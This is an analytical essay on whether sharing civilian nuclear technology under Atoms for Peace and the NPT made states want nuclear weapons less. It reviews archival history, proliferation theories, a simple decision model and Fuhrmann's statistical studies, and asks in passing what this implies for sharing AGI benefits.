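# Whether Sharing Civilian Nuclear Benefits Reduced or Increased States' Desire for Nuclear Weapons, and What This Suggests for AI

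## What Atoms for Peace offered and what it assumed states wanted

Atoms for Peace was the United States' program for sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries. President Dwight Eisenhower announced it to the United Nations on December 8, 1953. Over the following years, American agencies and companies supplied reactors, fuel, training and technical literature to dozens of governments. The Soviet Union, Canada, France and other suppliers ran their own programs. Civil nuclear cooperation is the general term for the transfer of nuclear technology, material or know-how between states for peaceful use.

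One hope behind Atoms for Peace was that states that received the civilian benefits of nuclear technology would want the bomb less. This idea, the satisfaction claim, concerns how much a government wants weapons, not its ability to make them. A reactor could make a government both better able to build a bomb and less inclined to do so, and much of the argument over Atoms for Peace comes from confusing ability with desire. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence now borrow Eisenhower's framework by name, as Hatz points out in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*. They raise a similar question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Would a share of the benefits persuade a government to forgo its own AGI program?

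Scholars have disagreed for decades about whether civilian nuclear programs lead to weapons. Victor Gilinsky, a US nuclear regulator, warned in the 1970s that energy programs offered "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons". Miller (2022) quotes and disputes that warning in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Miller grants that an energy program makes a state better able to build weapons, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the government more to lose from sanctions. Fuhrmann, by contrast, argues in a 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, that civil aid makes leaders more willing to start a weapons program because it creates a nuclear bureaucracy and a body of experts.

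### The proposal of 1953

American policy had rested on secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 in effect banned nuclear exports, and the Acheson-Lilienthal report warned that same year that civil and military atomic industries were largely the same industry. By 1953 the Soviet Union had its own weapons, and Eisenhower told the General Assembly in *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953) that the knowledge would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others".

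Eisenhower proposed that governments with nuclear material, including the United States and the Soviet Union, contribute uranium and fissionable material (the kind that can sustain a chain reaction) to an international agency. The agency would guard the material and allot it to medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity generation in places short of power. The contributions would begin to shrink the superpowers' stockpiles. The scheme could also start without a worldwide inspection system, an issue that had contributed to the failure of earlier talks.

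Eisenhower asked a good deal of the contributors but made no explicit demands of the recipients. His speech contained no pledge for them to sign, and he did not claim that a country with a reactor would stop wanting a bomb. Hatz describes Atoms for Peace as a grand bargain in which nations accepted oversight and limits on weapons work in exchange for technology, which fits the later arrangements better than the speech. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, the pledge came in August 1954, when Congress revised the Atomic Energy Act to allow exports to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. States put these promises into nuclear cooperation agreements, which are bilateral treaties or contracts that permit civil nuclear cooperation. Scholars later counted these agreements to measure how much help a country had received.

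Atoms for Peace offered modest help at first. A *Special Report* (1954) lists a reactor school at Argonne National Laboratory, courses at Oak Ridge, and help with research reactors and the enriched uranium to run them. Research reactors are small and make neutrons for experiments and medical isotopes, but they generate no electricity. Power reactors were to come later because American officials did not expect to have an economically competitive one for a decade or more.

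The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, ran the program with the State Department. By February 1957 they had counted 43 agreements, most of them for research reactors (State Department and AEC, 1957). Eisenhower had set aside 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels both reactors and bombs, for foreign users. Its price fell from $25 a gram to about $16. Except for small research quantities, the uranium could contain no more than 20 percent uranium-235, too little for what the AEC called weapons quality. The United States also offered $12 a gram for the plutonium that formed in the fuel.

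In return, a recipient kept records of its nuclear material, accepted inspection, and usually sent used fuel back to American plants for processing. The written terms were strict, but the Arms Control Association judges that American officials enforced them loosely and that other suppliers asked for less.

### Why suppliers shared

American policy papers of the time present Atoms for Peace mostly as a way to win friends, rather than to reduce other governments' desire for nuclear weapons. NSC 5507/2 governed the program from March 1955. The State Department and AEC list the policy's objectives: to keep American leadership in peaceful atomic energy, develop it quickly in friendly countries, hold the non-communist world together, forestall Soviet success in the same field, secure foreign uranium, and prevent the diversion of material to weapons. Only the last concerns proliferation, and it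 addresses what recipients do with the material rather than whether they want weapons.

Senior officials discussed the program in similar terms. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records their debate over reactors abroad. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, said that giving up the program would be disastrous for foreign policy, and he dreaded what would happen if the Soviets got ahead. Henry Cabot Lodge, ambassador to the United Nations, valued the program as a way to draw young leaders to the American side. Robert Cutler, who briefed the council, called it "a cruel deception" to promise cheap atomic power to countries that could not yet run the plants. Eisenhower was unimpressed and told the council to stress the positive side. No one in the recorded exchange argued that having a reactor would make a country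 less interested in a bomb.

Inspection and leverage were among the motives for the program. The State Department and AEC thought its most significant achievement might be a wider awareness that peaceful atomic energy needed international control, along with some practical steps toward it. The United States gained leverage because countries that ran their reactors on American enriched uranium depended on it for further deliveries. Commerce was another motive, and by 1957 about a dozen American companies were offering research reactors for export.

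Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Watson Institute, 2019) traces nuclear sharing to superpower rivalry. In this account, Soviet leaders shamed the United States in front of its client states, Washington responded with Atoms for Peace, and Moscow tried to outbid it. The two then cooperated on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, because sharing put their own dominance at risk. At first, only a few selected nations received Soviet help, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Union and the Atom*, a study of the years 1954 to 1958. But rivalry also weakened the terms that suppliers could set, because a government with two possible suppliers could hold out for easier conditions. During the talks on the new agency, Soviet diplomats backed India and other developing countries in opposing safeguards, according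 to *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*.

Fuhrmann tested suppliers' motives on a larger record of more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000. The data contain about 141,000 observations, each showing whether a pair of states signed an agreement in a given year. A military alliance nearly doubled the chance of an agreement, from 0.34 to 0.67 percent. Armed conflict between the two states cut it from 0.36 to 0.13 percent, while a shared enemy raised it only from 0.35 to 0.42 percent. In a later article, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann concludes that suppliers used civil nuclear aid to strengthen allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies, and finds very little support for the view that nonproliferation norms guided them.

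In the dissertation's results, states already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to get an agreement than states that were not (0.52 against 0.34 percent). If governments seek civil aid because they already want a weapon, aid and weapons programs will be correlated even where aid did not change whether governments wanted one. Every statistical study of how aid affected its recipients has to deal with this possibility, which is called reverse causation.

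### What officials thought recipients wanted

In an August draft memorandum, *Political and Psychological Effects of a US Program for Cooperation* (1954), CIA analysts predicted that developing countries in Asia and Latin America would value the prestige of taking part and the sign that a great power treated them as peers. They expected many of these countries to prefer cheap energy to a research reactor. They advised against tying the help to specific commitments in other fields, because Eisenhower's speech had led most countries to expect no political conditions. They thought the United States would gain mainly good will.

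A reactor might satisfy a government's desire for prestige or electricity, but it could also make another government worry about its security. In the same memorandum, the CIA analysts expected that if only Argentina or Brazil received a reactor, the other would react badly. They thought the problem would grow if the United States could not show that research reactors added nothing to military potential.

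By 1957 officials had also found that some governments wanted independence, which an American supply contract could not give them. The State Department and AEC reported that India and, to a lesser degree, Japan were reluctant to depend on the United States, and that these and some other countries appeared to be planning their own uncontrolled sources of nuclear material. In 1955 Isidor Rabi, who chaired the AEC's main advisory committee, had bluntly said nearly the opposite of the satisfaction claim. He told a State Department adviser that without effective controls, even India would go into the weapons business once it produced plutonium.

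The claim holds only if the benefits offered are the ones a government wants. A government that wants a bomb because it fears a neighbor gets little reassurance from an isotope laboratory. The Arms Control Association faults American officials for focusing so much on the scientific, commercial and political gains from exports that they neglected the security needs of recipient countries.

### How the same plants make fuel and bombs

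A bomb needs either plutonium or uranium with a high share of uranium-235. Fuhrmann explains that producing this material is by far the hardest part of making a bomb, and a civil fuel industry uses many of the same steps.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. In a gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder pushes the heavier molecules of a uranium gas toward the wall. Operators feed the slightly enriched remainder into another cylinder and repeat the process. Reactor fuel needs 2 or 3 percent uranium-235 by Fuhrmann's figures, and weapons need about 90 percent.

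A plant that enriches uranium to 3 percent uranium-235 for reactor fuel has already done most of the sorting needed to reach 90 percent for a bomb. In an idealized count, 1,000 atoms of natural uranium include 7 atoms of uranium-235. To reach 3 percent, the plant must remove about 767 of the other 993 atoms. To reach 90 percent, it must then remove only about 225 more.

Plutonium forms in reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium from used fuel, and the plutonium can then be used in new fuel or a weapon. States have most often planned to make weapon plutonium in research reactors, or in power reactors that use heavy water or graphite to slow neutrons, because these can run on natural uranium, which doesn't need to be enriched. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor of this kind.

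The light-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, is less convenient for making plutonium for weapons. The ordinary water that cools it absorbs too many neutrons for it to run on natural uranium, so it needs low-enriched fuel, which most owners buy abroad. Operators must also shut it down to remove fuel, which inspectors can notice. An owner without a reprocessing plant has used fuel and trained staff but no separated plutonium. Scholars therefore distinguish sensitive assistance, meaning help with enrichment or reprocessing plants, weapon-usable material or weapon design, from other nuclear assistance.

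### Safeguards and the exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the IAEA uses to detect diversion of nuclear material. A government declares what it holds, and inspectors check the records, measure samples, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. Inspectors can report diversion, but they cannot stop a government that has decided to divert material.

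The State Department and AEC admitted that by February 1957 the United States had carried out no inspections under its agreements, though it had not yet shipped much enriched uranium to any one country. They also noticed that their own objective covered the material America supplied but not the plutonium a recipient's reactor would make.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, turned the loose offer of 1953 into a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. Article IV gives all parties the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and those able to help must cooperate in doing so. Article VI commits the parties to negotiate toward disarmament.

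Diplomats often describe this as a bargain in which states accepted restraint in exchange for technology. *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), a review of recent archival work, reports that historians doubt this account. One of them, Dane Swango, argues that Article IV required little of the United States, because Washington continued to decide whom to help according to its broader interests. The superpowers also threatened sanctions and promised military protection, so it is difficult to tell whether the civil benefits led any particular state to sign.

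Fuhrmann's figures broadly support this. Over the whole period, NPT members were slightly less likely than other states to receive a cooperation agreement (0.32 against 0.40 percent a year). The gap is not statistically significant for the Cold War years alone, so it is safer to conclude only that joining the treaty earned a state no extra agreements. Because suppliers gave agreements to members and outsiders alike, the prospect of receiving one was a weak reason to join.

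### Exploration, pursuit and acquisition

Researchers studying whether aid changed states' demand for nuclear weapons usually measure that demand using three coded stages. Exploration means a government is seriously considering the bomb. Pursuit means it is taking major steps toward one, such as making a cabinet-level decision or building equipment with no civil use. Acquisition means it has one.

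All three measure what states do, which depends on ability as well as desire. If two governments want a bomb equally but only one has received a reactor and a few hundred trained physicists, that one can take steps the other cannot. Coders may therefore classify it as pursuing a weapon and leave the other coded as zero. The data would then show aid followed by a weapons program, even though neither government's desire had changed. Acquisition is an even worse measure of desire, since some states that tried hard to get a weapon never succeeded.

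The codes can also miss a government's desire for a weapon. A government may want one but hold back for fear of sanctions or of losing an ally. Or it may hedge, keeping the ability to build a weapon quickly without deciding to build one. If it hedges under cover of a civil program and leaves no trace of having discussed a weapon, it gets the same code as a government with no interest in one.

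## Theories of how civil nuclear aid changes the demand for weapons

Civil nuclear aid can change how much a government wants the bomb, which is the subject of the satisfaction claim. It can also change the cost and risk of a weapons program. Many of the best-known arguments on both sides are about cost and risk, even when they are worded in terms like "temptation".

The American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1983) printed excerpts from papers on both sides of the debate, presented at a 1982 physicists' conference in San Francisco. Bernard Spinrad called the connection between nuclear power and nuclear weapons tenuous. He argued that there was essentially no technical barrier to making weapons in any case, and that for over 25 years many countries had adopted nuclear power as "a trade-off against nuclear weapons". John Holdren called the connection dangerous and wanted every evaluation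 of nuclear energy to count it as a disadvantage. Spinrad's "trade-off" could mean either that countries with reactors stopped wanting a bomb or that they still wanted one and gave it up to get the reactors.

### What governments want from the bomb

Governments don't build nuclear weapons to get electricity, so electricity can't substitute for them. Whether another civilian benefit could do so depends on why governments want the weapons. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) compares explanations based on security, domestic politics and norms.

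In the security model, a government builds the bomb because it faces a military threat, usually a nuclear-armed rival, that it can't meet in any other way. A state too weak to build its own weapons looks for a nuclear ally instead. Each new arsenal gives another neighbor a reason to build one. On this account, China built nuclear weapons after American nuclear threats in the 1950s, India responded to China, and Pakistan to India.

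Civilian benefits do almost nothing to reduce the demand for weapons of a government in this position. An ally's promise of protection could reduce it, and so could confidence that rivals will stay non-nuclear. Each state would most like to be the only nuclear power in its region, but it will accept a region with none. From this point of view, the useful part of the NPT is the reassurance that rivals won't build weapons.

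Protection may not be enough to stop a state from seeking nuclear weapons either. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy studies West Germany's pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969 and suggests that a powerful ally may also need to threaten to abandon its client. A client that gives in to such a threat may not feel any safer. It may want the bomb as much as before but be unwilling to lose the alliance over it.

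Sagan doubts that threats explain every case. In the 1950s most of France's non-nuclear neighbors in Western Europe, including West Germany and Italy, faced at least as great a Soviet threat as France did, but only France built a bomb. Sagan also distrusts much of the evidence for the security model, because leaders like to describe their choices as matters of national security, and scholars too often start from a decision and work backward to a threat that "must" have caused it.

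The domestic politics model concerns who inside the country gains from a weapons program. Sagan names the nuclear energy establishment, parts of the military, and politicians whose party or voters favor the bomb. Scientists may promote a weapon because the work is exciting and brings money and prestige to their laboratories. They then find allies in the armed forces, and the coalition makes foreign threats sound as alarming as possible.

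Civilian benefits could satisfy some of these people. Sagan recommends offering them other sources of employment and prestige, and gives the example of joint non-military research between American and Russian laboratories in the 1990s. But a civil nuclear program is an awkward way to do this because it creates more people with nuclear careers to protect. If the reactors run late and over budget, their managers may turn to a weapons project to justify their funding, as Sagan thinks happened in India.

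In the norms model, governments want the bomb as a national symbol. Sagan compares weapons to flags, national airlines and Olympic teams, which leaders acquire because they believe a modern state must have them. This model is the most promising one for the satisfaction claim, because a power reactor can also be a symbol of modernity. Sagan also argues that the source of prestige changed from joining the nuclear club in the 1960s to belonging to the NPT by the 1990s.

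But prestige comes in different kinds. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, wanted a bomb so that French defense and foreign policy could be independent. A foreign reactor could not provide that independence for France or for India. To satisfy a wish for status, Sagan proposes something much bigger than a reactor: permanent seats on the UN Security Council for Japan, Germany and India, on condition that they stay non-nuclear.

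Sagan thinks that different models fit different countries, but accepts that the security model explains the most weapons programs, including those of the Soviet Union, China, Israel and Pakistan. A later comparison of case studies, *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that security concerns also shape domestic politics and norms. This counts against the satisfaction claim, because civilian benefits look best suited to governments that want status or have ambitious laboratories, which seem to be less common.

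### Leaders who depend on the world economy

*The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (Solingen, 1994) starts from another weakness in the security model. The threats to South Korea, Taiwan and Israel stayed roughly constant for thirty years, while some of these countries changed their nuclear policies. A frightened government might build a bomb, keep its rivals unsure whether it has one, or renounce the bomb to avoid an arms race, and we can't predict which from the threat alone. Alliances don't explain the choice either. Egypt, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all reversed their nuclear policies without a superpower's guarantee, while North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan and Israel kept their programs despite superpower commitments.

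In *Author's Response*, Solingen restates the argument of her book *Nuclear Logics*, which explains leaders' nuclear choices by how they keep power at home. Some leaders rely on economic growth through exports, foreign investment and access to world markets. A weapons program would endanger all of these, so such leaders have good reason to avoid one. Others rely on self-sufficiency, state and military enterprises, and nationalism. They have less to lose from isolation, and a bomb makes a good nationalist symbol.

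Taiwan is a useful test because it had an obvious security motive for wanting nuclear weapons. China threatened it with invasion and had tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, and the American commitment to defend Taiwan was in doubt. Yet Taiwan gave in to the kind of American pressure that other governments resisted. Solingen attributes this to the ruling party's dependence on foreign investment, export markets, capital and imported nuclear technology. Nuclear technology was only one of these dependencies, and probably not the largest.

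On this theory, civilian aid works mainly by giving an outward-looking government more to lose if it seeks a bomb, rather than by satisfying its wish for one. Aid could also strengthen groups that favor openness, such as exporters and banks, against their nationalist rivals. Solingen recommends rewards designed to do this and warns that sweeping sanctions can rally a country behind a defiant leader. Aid would have little effect on a government that sees dependence on foreign markets as a weakness.

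The theory also suggests how the evidence could wrongly appear to support the satisfaction claim. An outward-looking government is more likely both to buy foreign reactors and to avoid the bomb, so the two would be correlated even if the reactors had no effect. Solingen similarly argues that whatever led states to sign the NPT may also explain why they later complied with it.

Solingen limits the argument to countries that made their choices after the first five nuclear powers, in a highly integrated world economy. Solingen also allows for reversals. A government's restraint may last only as long as the coalition behind it, because outward-looking leaders can overplay nationalism, lose office or suffer from a global recession.

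### How aid could discourage a weapons program

The simplest theory is that civil nuclear aid gives a government what it wanted from a bomb. A government that wanted one mainly to prove its country's scientific standing might be content with a successful nuclear power program. Meeting its energy needs would not reduce its desire for a bomb in the same way, but it might still hold back for fear of losing the electricity.

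Hedging gives a government some of the benefits of a bomb without the expense and isolation of an open weapons program. Because its rivals know it could build a weapon quickly, it gets some deterrence, some status and some insurance against a worse future. Sagan cites a mid-1990s estimate that about thirty countries could have built nuclear weapons in a crash program. Solingen quotes an analyst who described Taiwan's activities as an attempt to get a nuclear option rather than weapons.

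Hedging only partly supports the satisfaction claim. The government has less need for a finished bomb, but it wants the option because it might want a bomb later. If its security gets worse, the civil program that had served as a substitute for a bomb would help it build one faster.

Dependence on foreign suppliers gives a government more to lose by pursuing a weapons program. Miller found that in 2017 only 12 countries made fuel rods for light-water reactors, while 31 had operating nuclear energy programs. Companies from five countries designed and built most of the world's power reactors. All five countries, and 11 of the 12 fuel makers, belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for nuclear exports. A government that relied on these suppliers risked losing fuel and equipment if they caught it building a bomb. Reactor operators, who need foreign fuel and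 parts, may also lobby their government to follow the rules.

Suppliers have used that dependence openly. From 1978 the United States required importers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those America had not supplied, and the Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992. The Obama administration tried to go further by making some cooperation agreements conditional on the recipient giving up enrichment and reprocessing (Carnegie Endowment 2017). Suppliers would not need such conditions if reactors alone removed the desire for a bomb. The conditions also require a supplier with enough influence to enforce them. *The End of Inhibition?* (Bell 2023) argues that a worsening balance of power and political polarization at home are making American nonproliferation policy less effective.

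Miller argues that a civil program makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect. Intelligence agencies can gather information through the program's purchases from foreign companies, its reactors and research centers are visible, and most civil facilities are under safeguards. A government that wants to avoid attention may do better without an energy program. It could secretly build gas centrifuges, which need no reactor and leave few signs for outsiders to find.

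Iraq illustrates the advantage of secrecy. In 1983 the CIA reported that it could not identify an Iraqi weapons program, and judged that Iraq would need a foreign reactor to build a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed. According to Miller, it was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon when the aftermath of the 1990–91 Gulf War ended the program.

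Detection and dependence work together. Other countries can threaten to cut off supplies only if they have a reasonable chance of discovering a weapons program, and discovery matters less to a government with little to lose. Neither mechanism makes a government want the bomb less. So although Miller's statistical tests found no significant link between energy programs and the pursuit of weapons, governments with energy programs may still have wanted weapons as strongly as before.

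### How aid could encourage one

The most obvious danger is that aid makes a weapons program easier. It trains physicists and engineers and gives them experience with radioactive materials, fuel and reactor controls. Even aid that looks harmless can help a weapons program. The Soviet Union trained North Korean nuclear scientists from the late 1950s and completed a research reactor there in 1965. Fuhrmann argues that this gave North Korea the knowledge to build another installation in the 1980s, where it made plutonium for a bomb.

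Holdren made the best-known argument based on cost. He wrote in 1983 that an energy program might become an "irresistible temptation" under a provocation too weak to make a government start from scratch. This argument works even if the government's desire for the bomb hasn't changed, because the bomb may now be cheap enough to build.

The theory of technological momentum goes further and holds that the technology changes what people want. Fuhrmann traces the idea to writers of the 1960s and 1970s, beginning with Lawrence Scheinman, who studied French atomic policy. In this account, scientists make one small advance after another, and the country moves closer to a weapon before its leaders have decided to build one. Eventually the remaining steps look short and interesting. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, recalled in 1954 that once he saw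 how to do it, "one had to at least make the thing".

Holdren called nuclear power an "attractive nuisance", a legal term for a hazard that draws in children, such as an unfenced swimming pool. The comparison fits momentum well because a pool can attract the neighbors' children even though its owner didn't build it for that purpose. Similarly, a supplier's or recipient's good intentions might not prevent the harm from nuclear aid.

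Momentum doesn't always lead to weapons, since Germany and Japan have long been technically able to build a bomb and have not done so. Fuhrmann replies that the theory predicts only that countries with civil programs are more likely to pursue weapons. His statistical tests found that countries that had received more civil aid were more likely to start a weapons program. It is harder to establish that momentum was the reason, because the same pattern would appear if aid only made weapons programs cheaper.

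Aid might also raise demand by giving influential people within the country a reason to want the bomb. It creates a nuclear bureaucracy with a budget to defend. The bureaucracy's scientists advise the government on what a bomb would cost and how soon they could build it, and few outsiders can check their answers. Demand could then rise without any change in the country's security. Finding out whether such agencies usually lobby for or against the bomb requires looking at their individual histories.

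Civil programs also provide political cover. A government can buy an enrichment or reprocessing plant and say it is for reactor fuel, and the NPT's guarantee of access to peaceful technology supports that explanation. Holdren called this a "legitimating cover" for activities that would otherwise look plainly military. Miller notes that the argument implies only that governments that start weapons programs have a better chance of finishing them, not that more governments will start them.

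A civil program draws more inspectors and spies, but it also offers an innocent explanation for much of what they see. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the equipment. In the 1970s the United States objected to exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, although the buyers justified every purchase as part of an energy program. Miller counts each objection as at least a partial success. The buyers' explanation was weak because enrichment and reprocessing plants make little economic sense for a country with only a few reactors.

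### A worked example

A simple inequality can separate these mechanisms. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that a government starts a weapons program if

pV > C + q(S + B)

Here p is the program's chance of success, V is the value the government places on having a bomb, and C is the cost of the program. q is the chance that other countries detect the program, S is the damage from sanctions, and B is the value of the civilian benefits the government would lose if the program were detected. The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected loss. The government starts the program only if V is greater than the expected loss divided by p.

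| Situation | p | C | q | S | B | Threshold for V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharing | 0.3 | 20 | 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Aid makes the program easier | 0.4 | 15 | 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 62.5 |
| Detection also becomes likelier | 0.4 | 15 | 0.6 | 20 | 0 | 67.5 |
| Benefits of 20 are also at stake | 0.4 | 15 | 0.6 | 20 | 20 | 97.5 |
| Benefits of 40 are at stake instead | 0.4 | 15 | 0.6 | 20 | 40 | 127.5 |

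Before sharing, the expected loss is 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 30, and dividing by 0.3 gives a threshold of 100. Aid raises the chance of success and lowers the cost, which alone would reduce the threshold to 62.5. Better detection and the risk of losing 20 in benefits raise it to 97.5, so sharing makes a weapons program slightly more attractive overall. If the government would lose 40 in benefits instead, the threshold rises to 127.5 and sharing makes a program much less attractive. Sharing leaves the threshold unchanged when the benefits are worth about 21.7.

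V stays the same throughout the table. A government that values the bomb at 110 would start a program before sharing but not with benefits of 40 at stake, so leverage deters it without making it want the bomb any less. Satisfaction would lower V itself, for example from 110 to 60, because the civil program had provided some of the status that the government hoped to get from a bomb.

The difference matters if a second supplier offers the same reactors and fuel without conditions. The government would then keep its benefits even if other countries caught it building a bomb, so B falls to zero. But its scientists keep their training, and the threshold drops to 67.5, well below its level before any sharing. The government that still values the bomb at 110 now starts a program, while the satisfied government, which values it at 60, does not.

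The other mechanisms fit the same inequality. Momentum and new lobbies raise V, at least for the people who make the decision. Political cover lowers q, or lowers S by making other countries hesitate to impose sanctions. Hedging fits if V is defined as the value a finished bomb adds beyond the option of building one. If a bomb is worth 110 and the option already provides 40 of that, V is 70.

The inequality treats the government as a single calculating person, contrary to Sagan's domestic politics model, and it leaves out the possibility that detection stops the program rather than only bringing punishment. Even so, it shows how a statistical average can hide real effects. Suppose two governments face the original threshold of 100. One values the bomb at 99 and stays out, while the other values it at 110 and starts a program. If both had received aid, with benefits of 20 at stake for the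 first and 40 for the second, the first government's threshold would have fallen to 97.5, leading it to start a program, and the second's would have risen to 127.5, keeping it out. There is one weapons program either way, so a researcher who compared the totals would conclude that aid had no effect. Yet aid would have reversed both governments' decisions without changing how much either wanted the bomb.

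## Statistical studies that found aid raised the risk of weapons programs

In the late 2000s, political scientists began using large datasets to test whether countries that received nuclear aid were more likely to start weapons programs or build a bomb. The best-known studies found that they were, but these studies measured governments' actions, which are only indirect evidence of how much those governments wanted a bomb.

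### How the studies compare countries

The data usually have one row for each country in each year, such as Argentina in 1968. Each row records how much aid the country had received by then, its wealth, its military rivalries and other traits, and whether it started a weapons program that year. Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation uses data of this kind from 1950 to 2000. A country leaves the data when it starts its first program.

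Few countries ever start a nuclear weapons program. Fuhrmann took the start dates from two published lists. On the list by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, 13 countries started programs between 1950 and 2000, which is roughly one start for every 500 of the nearly 6,900 rows in Fuhrmann's data. The list by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke adds some countries, such as Romania and Taiwan, omits Libya, and gives different dates for several other countries.

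To see which traits made a start more likely, Fuhrmann used a Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard is, roughly, the chance that a country without a weapons program will start one in a given year. The model assumes that

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that all countries share in year t. Each x is a trait of the country, such as the number of agreements it has received, and each b is a weight that the researcher estimates from the data. Whenever a country starts a program, the model compares it with all the countries that haven't yet started one. If the starters usually had more agreements than otherwise similar countries, the weight on agreements is positive. Comparing countries at the same point in time helps because agreements accumulated almost everywhere over these decades, and a method that didn't do this might mistake that trend for an effect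 of aid.

### Civil agreements and the start of weapons programs

Fuhrmann measured aid by counting the nuclear cooperation agreements each country had received. The total never falls, because a supplier can't take back training it has given. By 2000 the average country had about 15 agreements and Japan had 122. The count gives a training deal the same weight as a reactor sale, and it records what governments signed rather than what suppliers delivered.

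In the main model, the weight on agreements is 0.106. Each extra agreement therefore multiplies the hazard by exp(0.106), or about 1.11, which is an increase of 11 percent. Other traits had much larger effects:

| Change in a country's situation | Rise in hazard, Singh and Way dates | Rise in hazard, Jo and Gartzke dates |
|---|---|---|
| One more agreement | 11% | 12% |
| One more military dispute a year | 51% | 31% |
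| Industrial capacity above a set threshold | 325% | 236% |
| Having a long-running rival | 868% | 751% |

Comparing the effect of one agreement with the effect of having a rival understates aid's importance in the model, because a country either has a rival or doesn't, but it can sign dozens of agreements. About 21 agreements would raise the hazard as much as having a rival.

The 11 percent estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, which means that if agreements had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong up to one time in ten. It narrowly misses the usual standard of one time in twenty, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 24 percent per agreement. The result is slightly firmer with Jo and Gartzke's dates, reaching significance at the 5 percent level. Fuhrmann ran ten versions of the model in all, and the effect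 of agreements was positive in every one and significant at the 5 percent level in six.

These versions all rely on the same few weapons programs, so they provide much weaker support than ten independent tests would. The main model estimates weights for 12 variables from at most 13 program starts, while a common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per variable. With so few events, changing one date or omitting one country could noticeably alter the result.

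The estimate also depends heavily on the other variables in the model. When Fuhrmann looked at agreements alone, each one raised the hazard by less than 2 percent. The effect is probably larger in the main model because many of the largest recipients were rich countries, such as Japan, Italy and Belgium, that never started a program in these data. The main model compares countries of similar wealth, industry and security, so the 11 percent figure is reliable only if it adjusts for those differences correctly.

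The dissertation uses the example of Argentina, which had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, the year its weapons program began by Singh and Way's dates. The dissertation says that Argentina's hazard rose by 88 percent over the decade, apparently by adding 11 percent for each of the eight new agreements. But effects in a Cox model multiply, so eight agreements multiply the hazard by exp(8 × 0.106), or about 2.33. This is an increase of about 133 percent, so the dissertation understates its own result. If Argentina's risk of starting a program had been 0.2 percent a year in 1968, eight more agreements would have raised it to about 0.47 percent.

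The same arithmetic gives absurd results for the largest recipients. A country with Japan's 122 agreements would have a hazard about 400,000 times that of an otherwise identical country with none. The model can't be right over the whole range, though it may be a reasonable guide to the difference between 15 agreements and 23.

Some other results bear on what governments wanted. Solingen's theory predicts that governments opening their economies will avoid nuclear weapons, but Fuhrmann found that countries whose trade was growing relative to their economies were slightly more likely to start a program. This is weak evidence against the theory, because trade figures only roughly indicate which coalition holds power. NPT members' hazard of starting a program was about 90 percent lower than other countries' when using Singh and Way's dates, but the difference is not significant when using Jo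 and Gartzke's. Even a firm result could reflect whatever led states to sign the treaty rather than its benefits.

Fuhrmann interprets the main result as evidence that aid makes governments more willing to seek a bomb as well as better able to build one, though the statistics alone can't separate the two. In the dissertation, he supports this interpretation with the case of South Africa, where policymakers said the weapons program grew out of a technological "can-do mentality". He traces that attitude to cooperation with the United States, but acknowledges that South Africa was also increasingly isolated and worried about Cuban forces in Angola.

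### Fuhrmann's test for reverse causation

Reverse causation is a serious concern, because Fuhrmann found that countries already pursuing weapons were more likely than others to receive an agreement. In some cases, the order of events is evidence against it. The dissertation quotes the analyst Roberta Wohlstetter, who observed that American and Canadian help reached India before India showed a strong interest in nuclear explosives. But this doesn't rule out reverse causation, because a government can want a bomb for years without showing it.

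The dissertation therefore estimates two equations together. One predicts how many agreements a country has, partly from whether it is pursuing weapons. The other predicts whether it is pursuing weapons, partly from its agreements. The procedure has two stages:

1. Fuhrmann uses the background variables to predict each country's number of agreements and its likelihood of pursuing weapons.
2. Fuhrmann then puts the predicted number of agreements, in place of the actual number, into the equation for weapons pursuit, and does the reverse in the equation for agreements.

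The method works only if some background variables affect how many agreements a country signs but have no other influence on whether it seeks a bomb. Energy needs are a plausible example. If countries short of electricity sign more agreements for reasons unrelated to weapons, and also pursue weapons more often, the agreements are probably part of the reason.

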